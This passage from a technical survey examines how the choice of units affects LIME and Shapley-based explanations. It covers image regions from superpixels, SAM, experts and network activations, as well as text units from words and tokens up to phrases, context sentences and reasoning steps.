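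The bachelor's thesis *Comparison of Segmentation Techniques for Enhancing LIME-Based Explainability* (Ho, 2026) changed the settings of quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and SLIC one at a time on brain scans. Medium numbers of segments best balanced splitting regions apart against merging them too much. Felzenszwalb's regions followed the anatomy most closely, while quickshift was sensitive to its settings and could highlight strong edges outside the tumour. Changing one setting at a time cannot show how settings interact, and quickshift's kernel size and maximum distance do interact.

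### When units contain the answer

In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) found another way units can distort a comparison. They explained a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. The units were whole organs (about nine per explanation), regular three-dimensional cells, or the same cells split along organ borders. They removed units in order of importance and in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. To compare scans, they rescaled each curve so that the intact scan scored 1 and a scan with every unit removed scored 0.

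| What the scores explain | Whole organs | Regular cells | Cells split at organ borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue the network outlined | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| False detections | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular cells ranked first for the outlined tissue and last for false detections. Before the rescaling, they also had the largest gap for false detections, so the rescaling alone changed which segmentation ranked first there.

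Regular cells have an advantage for the outlined tissue because some of them contain it. Removing such a cell removes what the network is supposed to find, so the output falls sharply. This makes the ranking look good but shows little about what else the network uses. Regular cells also cover more of the scan than the organ-based units, which leave out the background. Brioso and colleagues therefore call comparisons based only on these scores "not entirely fair". They tested only eight scans and regard the results as preliminary.

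## Image units taken from objects, experts or the network

Superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and position, but an explainer can use other units, such as the text boxes on scanned pages. Telnoff and colleagues point out that LIME fits its regression to the ones and zeros that record which regions are present, rather than to the picture. It therefore works with any set of regions, and each set produces a different regression problem. The regions can come from an object recognition model, a subject expert or the classifier being explained.

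### Objects and their parts

Segment Anything (SAM), a neural network from 2023, outlines the objects in a picture without needing a list of object types. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, use it to supply LIME's units. Their method, DSEG-LIME, has six steps:

1. Run SAM on a grid of 32 by 32 points, which produces many regions of different sizes.
2. Discard regions smaller than 500 pixels.
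3. Arrange the rest in a tree. For two regions $s_1$ and $s_2$, compute the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$, which is $|s_1\cap s_2|/|s_2|$. If the share reaches a set threshold, $s_2$ becomes a part of $s_1$.
4. Take the regions at the top of the tree and give any leftover pixels to the nearest one.
5. Run LIME on these regions.
6. If the user wants more detail, divide the highest-scoring regions into their parts and run LIME again.

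Suppose a car covers 10,000 pixels and its door covers 1,500, of which 1,450 lie inside the car's outline. The share of the door inside the car is 0.97 and the share of the car inside the door is 0.145, so the door becomes a part of the car.

Users control the detail through the depth of the tree, the number of regions to divide and the minimum size. For a photograph of an airliner, the first round highlighted the whole aircraft and the second its body. For a banana, SAM found no parts, so both rounds produced the same explanation. SAM can also fail to divide an image at all, as with a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, which it returned as a single region. This left LIME with nothing to compare, whereas SLIC still divided the picture.

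Explain Any Concept, another method from 2023, combines SAM's regions with Shapley values but keeps the regions in a flat list. Knab and colleagues compared it with DSEG-LIME using a ResNet and 50 pictures. The regions it highlighted alone preserved the prediction for 35 pictures, compared with 20 for DSEG-LIME. But it took about 40 times as long and needs access to the network's internals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) adds that Explain Any Concept could explain predictions on medical images with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

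### Why whole objects do well in deletion tests

Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with four superpixel methods on 100 pictures classified by the network EfficientNetB4. They tuned the superpixel methods to produce about as many regions as SAM, which averaged 21 per picture. Each explanation highlighted up to three regions with scores well above the average. Two measures, both better when higher, are preservation, the number of pictures that keep their predicted class when only the highlighted regions are visible, and deletion, the number that lose it when those regions are hidden.

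| Source of regions | Preservation | Deletion | Mean rating by users (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 77 | 72 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 3.25 |
| Compact watershed | 79 | 44 | 2.59 |

SAM's regions have a large lead in the deletion test but not in the preservation test, probably because one region often contains the whole object. Hiding that region removes all the direct evidence, whereas hiding three superpixels can leave enough of the object for the network to recognise it. In the preservation test, part of the object may be enough, so keeping the whole object helps little.

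The second-round results fit this account. When DSEG-LIME divided the most important objects into parts, deletion fell from 72 to 45 and preservation from 77 to 63, although the highlighted area hardly shrank. The removal rule may also have helped SAM's regions, because LIME filled each hidden region with its mean colour, which hides a gorilla better when the whole animal is one region.

The lead of SAM's regions over SLIC in deletion also depends on the network. It was 16 pictures for ResNet-101, 8 for a vision transformer and 3 for ConvNeXt. Scores for SAM's regions varied only slightly less across repeated runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.010, compared with 0.011 or 0.012 for the others.

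The ratings in the table come from 87 people who ranked the five explanations for 20 of the pictures. They put SAM's regions first in 1,042 of 1,740 rankings, or 60%. The researchers named the predicted class and asked which picture best explained it. Participants could not know what the network had used, so a clean outline of the gorilla was a natural choice for "gorilla". The study is good evidence that people find object units readable, but not that those units match what the model uses. Knab and colleagues themselves caution that an explanation can seem intuitive without reflecting how the model works.

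### Outlines drawn by users

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets users define the regions. A user outlines an object by hand or uploads a mask, such as one marking the lesions in a lung scan. K-means then divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel crosses it. The user chooses the number of superpixels on each side, and the tool suggests numbers that keep them about the same size. User-defined regions help when colour is a poor guide to an object's boundary, as with a zebra's stripes, a building behind branches or a skin lesion with blurred edges.

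Twenty people tried LIMEcraft and ordinary LIME on five photographs. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, with the widest gaps for border placement and control over the number of superpixels. They disagreed on whether they wanted to use LIMEcraft in future. The questionnaire recorded their opinions and did not test whether they found more faults in the model.

Hryniewska and colleagues also added noise to ten images of handwritten digits. Under strong noise, LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's, even though both used k-means. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because the hand-drawn outline of the digit stayed fixed while LIME's borders could move.

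LIMEcraft can also change a region instead of hiding it. In one example, a skin-lesion classifier predicted a mole with 55% probability. When the researchers changed only the lesion's colour, the prediction switched to a benign keratosis with 99.8% probability. Hiding the lesion could not have isolated the effect of colour, because it removes colour, shape and texture together.

Hand-drawn units are limited because people outline only what they notice. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that a user who overlooks a lesion will not mark it. K-means may then put the lesion in the same superpixel as healthy skin.

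### Cell nuclei and organs

Specialists often agree on which objects matter in a medical image. In tissue slides, these include cell nuclei. *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology* (Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues, 2021) uses nuclei as LIME's units, with outlines taken from existing annotations or from a network trained to find nuclei. Graziani and colleagues cut the background into nine squares because one large background unit could score highly just because of its size.

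They explained a classifier that detects tumours. Tumour nuclei had an average score of 0.022 and background squares −0.018. When they replaced the classifier with an untrained network, the scores fell almost to zero, so the scores reflect something the classifier had learned.

The evidence for more reliable rankings is weaker. Across three reruns with different random seeds, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with nuclei and 0.015 with ordinary LIME. That is an improvement, but at 0.18 most of the order still changed between runs. Agreement on the top-ranked unit's score was higher, at 0.62 with nuclei and 0.38 with ordinary LIME. Three of five specialists found the nuclei easier to understand than ordinary LIME and a heat map. Two said that the explanations increased their confidence in the model, which is useful only if the model is reliable.

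Using nuclei as units also assumes that the fine detail lies in the nuclei. If the classifier relied on the tissue between them, the explanation could show this only through nine coarse squares.

Brioso and colleagues faced a similar choice with body scans, using organ outlines from a program called TotalSegmentator. By their rescaled scores, regular cells did best for correctly outlined tissue, and cells split at organ borders did best for false detections. A second measure gave the same order for false detections. When the highest-ranked units were removed first, the rescaled score changed by an average of 0.82 with split cells, 0.71 with whole organs and 0.53 with regular cells.

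The maps suggest why splitting the organs helped. One part of an organ could encourage a false detection while another counted against it. A whole organ's score gives only the net effect, so it can be near zero even when its parts have strong, opposing effects. However, Brioso and colleagues used 2,000 samples and two hours per explanation for several hundred split cells, compared with 1,000 samples and about an hour for roughly nine whole organs. They consider organ-based maps easier to interpret clinically, but no clinicians evaluated them.

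### Regions from the network's activations

SAM and human experts identify objects without using the classifier, but units can also come from the classifier's own layers. In a convolutional network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every location in the picture. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, and later layers to larger patterns such as objects.

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, group pixels with similar activations. Their method, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), first enlarges the activations of $L$ layers to the same size. It then describes each pixel $p$ by

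$$v_p=\left(\frac{a_1(p)}{(1+c_1)\,\lVert a_1(p)\rVert},\;\dots,\;\frac{a_L(p)}{(1+c_L)\,\lVert a_L(p)\rVert}\right)$$

where $a_l(p)$ is the list of activations from layer $l$ and $c_l$ is the number of values in it. Dividing by the length $\lVert a_l(p)\rVert$ prevents layers with large activations from dominating. K-means sorts the pixels into $K$ clusters, and each connected piece of a cluster becomes a superpixel.

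The factor $1+c_l$ gives more weight to early layers, which have shorter lists. Boubekki and colleagues mostly use three layers of ResNet-18, with lists of 128, 256 and 512 values. If two pixels' activations differ by the same angle in each layer, the first layer contributes about 16 times as much as the last to the squared distances that k-means uses.

The choice of layers and the number of clusters change what the regions capture. Regions from the earliest layer alone follow edges and changes in colour. In a photograph of a woman beside a car, later layers and five clusters put her in the same region as the wheels, but ten clusters put her in a separate region. The photograph comes from a collection with no class for people, so Boubekki and colleagues conclude that she matters little to the classifier. That is plausible, but areas with similar activations may still affect the output differently.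 K-means also starts from random centres, and another run with the same settings divided this photograph differently.

Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations from all the bird pictures in the collection. One cluster contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, and in one picture it also contained a watermark. A person would not draw such a unit or have a name for it, but the grouping suggests that the network treats the watermark like a feature of birds, which SAM's outline of the bird would not reveal.

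To test NAS, they averaged each of five explanation methods' scores within each NAS region and compared the highlighted area with a box around the bird. With ResNet-18, NAS increased the share of close matches for all five methods, by 2.4 to 21.1 percentage points, while SLIC reduced it for two. The activations therefore help separate a bird from its background, but a close match does not show that the prediction depends on the whole bird.

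In a test that hid the least important regions first, NAS and SLIC scored about the same. Boubekki and colleagues also searched for a removal order that would maximise this score. For one photograph, the order they found hid the bird first, and the network still recognised the bird from its silhouette. A ranking can therefore score highly even if it treats the object as the least important region.

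NAS also gives up an advantage of ordinary superpixels, which let a user compare two classifiers region by region.

### Refining the cut where scores are high

All these methods except DSEG-LIME fix the units before they compute any scores. SHAP's Partition Explainer, which halves rectangles and scores them with the Owen value, refines its units as it scores them. At each step it divides the region with the highest total score, until it reaches its limit on model runs.

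This saves work because halving every region quickly increases the number of comparisons. After $d$ rounds, there are $2^d$ regions, and the Owen formula requires comparing each one in $2^d$ contexts. Six rounds would need $4^6$, or 4,096, comparisons. But straight cuts don't follow the picture's content, so isolating an object can take many of them.

Rashid and colleagues keep this way of refining but replace the rectangles. Their method, ShapBPT, starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

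$$\mathrm{dist}=c^2\cdot a\cdot\sqrt{p}$$

Here $a$ and $p$ are the area and perimeter of the merged region, and $c^2$ measures its spread of colour by squaring the difference between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel and adding the squares. Uniform regions merge early, and the area term keeps the branches similar in size. The result is a tree with the whole picture at the top. The explainer then works down the tree, opening the branches with the highest scores.

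Although the scores determine which branches to open, the borders still depend on colour, so a zebra's black and white stripes may end up in separate branches. The explainer may also never divide a region whose halves have opposite effects, because if one half adds 0.5 to the output and the other subtracts 0.5, the region's total is zero.

SAM's regions would avoid some of the dependence on colour, but they do not fit the Owen formula directly, because it requires groups that either nest inside one another or do not overlap. Rashid and colleagues note that SAM's raw regions often overlap and have no hierarchy. They suggest, but have not yet tested, painting the regions from largest to smallest, so that each pixel belongs to only one, and then merging neighbours into a tree.

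The tests of ShapBPT covered seven tasks, including image classification, object detection and finding defects in hazelnuts. ShapBPT did better overall than SHAP's rectangles, LIME and several methods based on gradients. With only 100 model runs per picture, it beat most of its competitors. In one task, the "model" output the share of the object's pixels that was visible. Overlap with the object's outline is a fair test in that task because the correct answer is known.

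Applying the same measure to real networks assumes that the model should rely on the whole object. With one vision transformer, ShapBPT's maps stayed on the object, while every other method gave considerable importance to the background. Rashid and colleagues count this in ShapBPT's favour, but if the transformer does use the background, the other methods' maps are more accurate. ShapBPT also led on insertion and deletion scores, which depend on the model's output and not on human outlines, so its advantage is probably not just that its maps look neater.

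Twenty people each ranked four kinds of map for four pictures. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, the heat-map method Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%.

### When a readable unit hides what the model uses

Brioso and colleagues favour organ units because people can interpret them, though they accept that no partition perfectly matches the model's internal representation. Boubekki and colleagues worry more about this mismatch, because units chosen without regard to the model can make the explanation misleading.

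A readable unit can hide which of its features mattered. EfficientNetB4 labelled an animal that is half horse and half zebra as a zebra, with a probability of 0.17. DSEG-LIME's first round highlighted the entire animal, so the network could have used its shape, its stripes or both. The second round highlighted only areas with a zebra-like pattern, which showed that the pattern mattered most.

A model may also need only part of an object. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for the smallest sets of SLIC superpixels that preserve at least 90% of a class's score when everything else is blurred. One picture often has several such sets. For example, the front half of a dog might be enough on its own, and so might the back half, but a single score for the whole dog would not show this.

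Additive scores for the parts do not fully solve this problem. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) divided their husky photograph into 11 segments, and LIME scored the top two at 0.41 and 0.33. Adding the second segment to the first raised the probability of "Eskimo dog" only from 77% to 81%, far less than its score suggests. The mean-colour fill may explain part of this, but the example shows why it helps to test parts alone as well as score them.

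Units drawn from the model, by contrast, are harder to interpret. The cluster of heads, feathers and a watermark may match the network's own distinctions more closely than "bird" does, but readers learn little from its score until someone has inspected many examples. That extra work can be worthwhile when looking for faults, because an unexpected grouping may be the first sign of a shortcut.

A practical compromise is to start with readable units, divide the important ones and show the parts to the model separately. If only one part preserves the prediction, the model probably relies on that part. If every part preserves it, the model may be responding to a texture that they share. Changing the colour or pattern without hiding the region can test this. The search can still miss a small watermark if the initial units merge it with a background whose other contents cancel its effect. Repeating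 the explanation with regions from the network's activations may reveal it.

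## Words, tokens, phrases and sentences as units of text

Text is already divided into words, so an explainer doesn't need a superpixel-like algorithm to find its units. Some choices remain, because the same word can appear twice with opposite effects, a language model may process one word in several pieces, and the meaning may depend on a whole phrase or sentence.

### One unit per word or one per position

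By default, LIME treats a text as a bag of words, so switching off "good" deletes every "good" in the text. The sentence "The food was good but the service was not good" has ten words but only eight units. LIME is case-sensitive, so it counts "The" and "the" as different units.

The bow setting in the LIME package lets users make each word position a separate unit instead. LIME then replaces removed words with a placeholder rather than deleting them, so differences between the two kinds of explanation reflect both changes.

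Other packages that run LIME have different defaults. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* treats each word position as a separate unit unless the user asks for a bag of words. ferret, a library for explaining language models, also treats positions separately, but its units are the word fragments that the model processes. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore use different units even though both are labelled "LIME".

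ELI5, another explanation library, offers a similar option. Its documentation gives the example of a classifier that reacts to a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end. A surrogate that ignores positions cannot reproduce this behavior. The documentation warns that using positions can make the explanation noisier and may require more samples.

### Three explanations of "not good"

Suppose that a toy model adds 1 to its output for each plain "good" and subtracts 1 for each "not good". For the sentence about the food and the service, the output is 0. All words other than "good" and "not" have no effect. The Shapley values depend on the units:

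| Units | Scores |
|---|---|
| Distinct words | "good" +1, "not" −1 |
| Positions | first "good" +1, second "good" 0, "not" −1 |
| Positions, with "not good" as one unit | first "good" +1, "not good" −1 |

When the units are distinct words, adding "good" before "not" puts two plain "good"s into the text and raises the output by 2. Adding it after "not" gives one plain "good" and one "not good", which cancel out, so the average is +1. This shows that "good" helps and "not" hurts, but a reader cannot tell whether the model scored the food or the service as good.

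Treating each position as a separate unit shows that the first "good" is the helpful one. The second "good" scores 0 even though the model uses it, because it adds 1 without "not" and subtracts 1 with "not", and these effects average out. Deleting it from the full sentence would raise the output from 0 to 1.

Phrases give the clearest account of the opinion, with praise for the food and criticism of the service. But they don't show how the model reached the negative score. A model that had memorised "not good" as a negative expression would get the same explanation as one that reverses the sentiment of any word after "not".

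All three sets of scores add up to the correct output, so their sums can't be used to choose between them. The phrase is better for a user who wants to know what the reviewer disliked, but testing how the model handles negation requires "not" as a separate unit.

Another approach keeps the words separate and adds a term for the pair to the surrogate, as ELI5's default surrogate does for adjacent words. A surrogate with +1 for each "good" and −2 for each "not good" reproduces the toy model exactly. The −2 is the joint effect of the two words, and adding the +1 for "good" gives the phrase's own score of −1.

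### When a word is repeated

Repeating a word can change an explanation even if it does not change the prediction. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME with Anchors. Anchors looks for the shortest list of words that keeps the prediction the same in at least 95% of altered texts. It treats every position separately and replaces each word outside the list with a placeholder half the time.

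Their test model labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When the review had four "very"s, Anchors returned both words, but with five it returned only "good". All four "very"s disappear in one out of 16 altered texts, so keeping "good" preserves the label in 93.75% of them, which is too few for Anchors to return "good" alone. All five disappear in only one out of 32, so keeping "good" preserves the label in 96.9%, which is enough.

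LIME's bag of words removes every "very" together and gives "very" and "good" equal scores, however often "very" appears. Shapley values show that the choice of units alone can change the scores. If each distinct word is a unit, "very" and "good" score 1/2 each. If each position is a unit and "very" appears five times, "good" scores 5/6 and each "very" scores only 1/30.

Lopardo and Garreau call the behaviour of Anchors undesirable. The behaviour is reasonable if the question is whether any particular "very" matters, since the other four can replace it. But it would mislead a reader who wants to know which words the model's output depends on.

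### What LIME's text scores measure

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the values that LIME's scores for text approach as the number of samples grows. Their models receive a TF-IDF weight for each word (term frequency–inverse document frequency). The weight is high if the word is frequent in the text but rare in the collection the text comes from. For word $j$ it is

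$$\phi_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times the word appears in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $N_j$ is the number of those texts that contain the word. The denominator scales the list of weights to a length of 1. Suppose a collection has 999 reviews, with "the" in all of them and "good" in 99. Then $v_j$ is 1 for "the" and 3.3 for "good". If the model ignores capital letters, both words appear twice in the example sentence, so "good" has 3.3 times the weight of "the".

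A linear model multiplies each word's weight $\phi_j$ by a coefficient $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results. LIME's score for a word is about $1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$, and it is close to zero when the coefficient is zero. The factor is greater than 1 because the weights are scaled, so when LIME deletes other words, the weights of the remaining ones rise.

The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and no dominant word, but Mardaoui and Garreau found a close match at LIME's default width, in 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words. This supports using LIME's bag of words for models that ignore word order. The result doesn't extend to phrases such as "not good", because a model that receives only TF-IDF weights has no information about which word followed "not".

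Their formulas also show how LIME divides a joint effect. If a model outputs 1 only when $p$ different words are all present, each word's score approaches $6/((p+1)(p+2))$ for a long text and a wide kernel.

| Words needed | LIME for text | Shapley value | LIME for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

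LIME's text scores shrink more slowly than its image scores because, for text, LIME first picks a random number of words to delete. This makes samples with nearly all words intact fairly common, whereas the coin flips used for images very rarely leave an image nearly intact. For a pair such as "not" and "good", all three columns agree.

The kernel width still matters. In one review, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. The sample weights also ignore repetition, so deleting a word that appears ten times counts as one deletion.

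### Pieces of words

Most language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary rather than as whole words. A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into these tokens. One common type, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a list of merges. It learned this list by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair in a large collection of texts. If the list contains s+p, i+n, in+g, e+n, d+ing and en+ding, in that order, the word "spending" becomes "sp" and "ending", because no merge joins these two. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives this split as an example of why single tokens can make poor units.

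Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and split rarer ones into several tokens. Explainers that score tokens therefore often combine the scores for each word afterwards. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the tokens' SHAP values, so that the word scores still add up to the model's output. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the token scores instead. In one of its examples, a tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents". If these scored 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the word would score 0.6 by addition and 0.2 by averaging. An unsplit word with a score of 0.4 would rank below "ailments" if the scores were added, but above it if they were averaged.

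Even adding the pieces' scores does not generally give the score the word would have as a single unit, because splitting a unit changes how joint effects are shared. Suppose "not remarkable" lowers the output by 1, but only as a whole phrase. "Remarkable" has a Shapley value of −1/2 as one token, but if the tokenizer splits it in two, the pieces' values add up to −2/3.

Removing one token can also create a different word, as when "spending" loses "sp" and becomes "ending". Changing one word of a multi-word name causes a similar problem. The paper on Captum, a library of explanation methods, warns that replacing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city produces a place that doesn't exist, which may affect the output in unexpected ways. Captum therefore lets users define the units themselves. In one prompt about a person, the units are the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun.

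Sometimes a word's tokens are more informative separately than as a whole word. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) examined words with negative prefixes and suffixes, such as "un" in "unhappy". When models classified the sentiment of single words, the negative prefix or suffix often scored highly. Adding the tokens' scores together would hide this, just as scoring a phrase as one unit hides the role of "not". The pattern did not appear when the task was to detect negation instead of sentiment.

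Rebuilding words from tokens can also introduce errors. The news study found merged words such as "nationalismfueled" and needed extra rules to separate them.

### Languages without spaces

LIME's default rule for finding words splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the rule returns everything between two punctuation marks as one unit. In 食物很好，但是服务不好 ("the food is good, but the service is not good"), the units are the two clauses. For a Chinese version of the toy model, they would score +1 and −1, which happens to be a useful explanation. Without the comma, the whole sentence would be a single unit, and its score would not show the separate effects of its parts.

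LIME can also use single characters as units. This separates 不 ("not") from 好 ("good"), but it also splits 服务 ("service") in two, and in bag-of-words mode both appearances of 好 become one unit again. The usual solution is a word segmentation program, which divides the text using a dictionary or a trained model. The units then depend on the program's conventions. If it treats 不好 as one word, LIME produces the phrase explanation, and if it treats 不好 as two words, LIME produces the explanation by positions.

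### Building phrases from joint effects

Sokol and Flach suggest using n-grams, which are runs of $n$ adjacent words, to keep the connections between words that a bag of words loses. But two-word groups in a sentence, such as "was not" and "not good", overlap, so they do not form a partition. Starting in 2018, researchers developed methods that choose phrases by examining the model.

The first of these, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), builds a tree from the bottom up. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, score a phrase by splitting the output of each layer of the network into two parts, one due to the phrase and one due to everything else. The tree grows as follows:

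1. Score every word separately and put the words in a queue, ordered by score.
2. Add the highest-ranked groups to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and rank the result by how much the score changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all words are in the tree.

In "not very good", the tree joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative. Such trees can show where a model makes a mistake. One network that classified film reviews correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, but wrongly scored the two together as positive. Scores for single words would not have shown where the error arose.

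The change in step 3 includes the new word's own effect, so it doesn't measure joint effects alone. In the toy model, adding "not" to "good" changes the score by −2, while adding "good" to "not" changes it by −1. The order in which the tree grows can therefore affect which phrases it contains.

Evidence that the trees help people is limited. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which 11 people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two networks. ACD was the only method that beat guessing for photographs from ImageNet, but this is weak evidence that the trees help when the units are phrases.

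Xisen Jin and colleagues argued in 2020 that a phrase's score should not depend on the particular words around it. They replaced the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model and averaged the effect of removing the phrase. In the same year, Hanjie Chen and colleagues introduced HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly divides it where the joint effect between the two sides is weakest. In the toy sentence, "not" and "good" would be the last words to separate. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this procedure works with any type of model, whereas ACD's scores need access to the network. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists film reviews as the test data for both methods.

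FRED, a later method that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) present in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, doesn't use a tree or require words to be adjacent. It looks for the smallest set of positions whose joint removal lowers the average prediction by a chosen share, 15% by default. In "poor drinks, decent food, great service", one candidate is the pair "decent" and "great". FRED compares the average prediction over all altered texts with the average over those that lack both words. Lopardo and colleagues limit the sets to ten words because they think a longer list would not help a reader.

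### Units for a language model's context

A language model often answers a question using documents supplied by the user or a search engine. Context attribution scores each part of these documents by how much it contributed to the model's answer. The documents are far longer than a film review, so the size of the units also determines how much computation the scoring takes.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's approach to this task. A unit can be any part of the context, from a word to a document, but the paper mostly uses sentences. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability $p$ that the model would still write the same answer. It then fits a linear surrogate to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, using Lasso to set most scores to zero.

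In one example, 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence context were enough to estimate a score for each sentence. Ordinary regression could not estimate 98 scores from 32 samples, but Lasso can succeed because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Treating every word as a unit would multiply the number of scores to estimate.

ContextCite includes each sentence in a sample with a probability of one half and weights all samples equally, so without Lasso's penalty its scores would approach Banzhaf values. Three sentences that an answer needs together would then have a lower total score than one passage containing all three.

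Sentences can also be too coarse, because a sentence may contain several facts and a user may want the source of one number or name. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, score single tokens instead. For every token in the context, their method stores a numerical summary of the words before it. For a token in the answer, it looks up the most similar stored summaries and checks whether the same token came next. A simple classifier based on this lookup replaces the language model, so exact Shapley values can be computed with little computation. Users can add the token scores to get scores for sentences.

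TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 questions with marked sources, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. Its advantage over ContextCite was much smaller. When both picked five sentences from Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley scored 0.417 and ContextCite 0.412 on a measure that combines precision and recall. On news summaries, removing ContextCite's top sentences lowered the probability of the summary more than removing TokenShapley's did.

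Neither result isolates the effect of the units, because the methods also compute their scores differently. TokenShapley explains the lookup classifier and depends on exact matches between tokens, so it can miss a source that the model paraphrased.

A July 2026 comparison has the same limitation. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested TokenShapley, ContextCite and two methods based on leaving out parts of the context. On questions that require several documents, removing the top-ranked part reduced one model's log-probability for the answer by 41.7 when ContextCite ranked the parts and by 0.9 when TokenShapley did. But ContextCite is built to predict the effects of removal, so this test favours it. With another model, TokenShapley scored slightly higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.49, in a test of whether the top three of six passages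 were necessary and sufficient for correct answers.

Trinh and colleagues also found a problem that no choice of units can solve. When they trained models on some of the facts that later appeared in the context, scores tended to fall for the three methods that measure the answer's probability, because a model that already knows a fact can answer without the passage. A low score may therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. The model keeps that knowledge whether a sentence or a whole document is removed.

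### Sentences of written reasoning

When a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, those steps can also be units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of every earlier token on each generated token. For each pair of sentences, it then averages the scores between their tokens to measure how strongly the earlier sentence influenced the later one.

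The averaging rule affects the result. If a sentence of 10 tokens influences one of 20 tokens through a single number, with a score of 1, the average over all 200 pairs is only 0.005. TokenShapley adds scores instead, and another method, Tokengeist, takes the highest score when it moves from sentences to larger units. The three rules can each put a different sentence first:

| Token scores in the sentence | Sum | Average | Highest |
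|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.9 and three of 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 | **0.9** |
| Ten of 0.1 | **1.0** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two of 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.3 |

Adding the scores within a sentence favours long sentences, while averaging them favours short ones. Removal-based methods can avoid this choice by removing whole sentences and measuring the effect.

Generated text raises another difficulty, because later steps repeat or summarise earlier ones. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline's AI agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single round of attribution gave the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The attribution missed the customer's health reason, which the agent had used in an earlier message to work out whether the customer was eligible.

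Tokengeist therefore repeats the attribution for each earlier message the agent wrote, until it reaches messages from outside. On one set of conversations, this raised the share of original sources it found from 18% to 87%, averaged over its two strongest scoring methods. Smaller units alone would not have done this, because the sources influenced the answer mainly through the intermediate messages.

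### Tests that change the unit

Tang and colleagues also compared words and sentences as units with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Using 20 conversations and 122 statements, they measured how well the links between messages matched a reference. With average attention, which records how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, sentences scored 0.16 higher than words on the first set of conversations and 0.13 higher on the second. With AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the context, words did better than sentences, increasing the share of original sources found by 0.28 on the second set.

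This is probably because attention often concentrates on punctuation and common words. Averaging over a sentence smooths out these peaks, but when the units are single words, one peak can determine the score of a whole message. AttnTrace benefits from smaller units because it can include or exclude text more precisely, although it needs far more computation. The sample is small, but it shows that the best unit can depend on the scoring method even when the model and texts stay the same.

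A fair comparison also has to keep the amount of highlighted text equal, since a highlighted sentence covers more text than a highlighted word. *More Than Words* limited highlighting to 10% of the text in its surveys and cut off sentences that went over the limit.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length in a larger experiment. Four language models answered 585 queries and cited the supporting parts of a document divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. A citation identifies the text a model gives as evidence and does not measure what influenced the answer, but it raises the same question about units.

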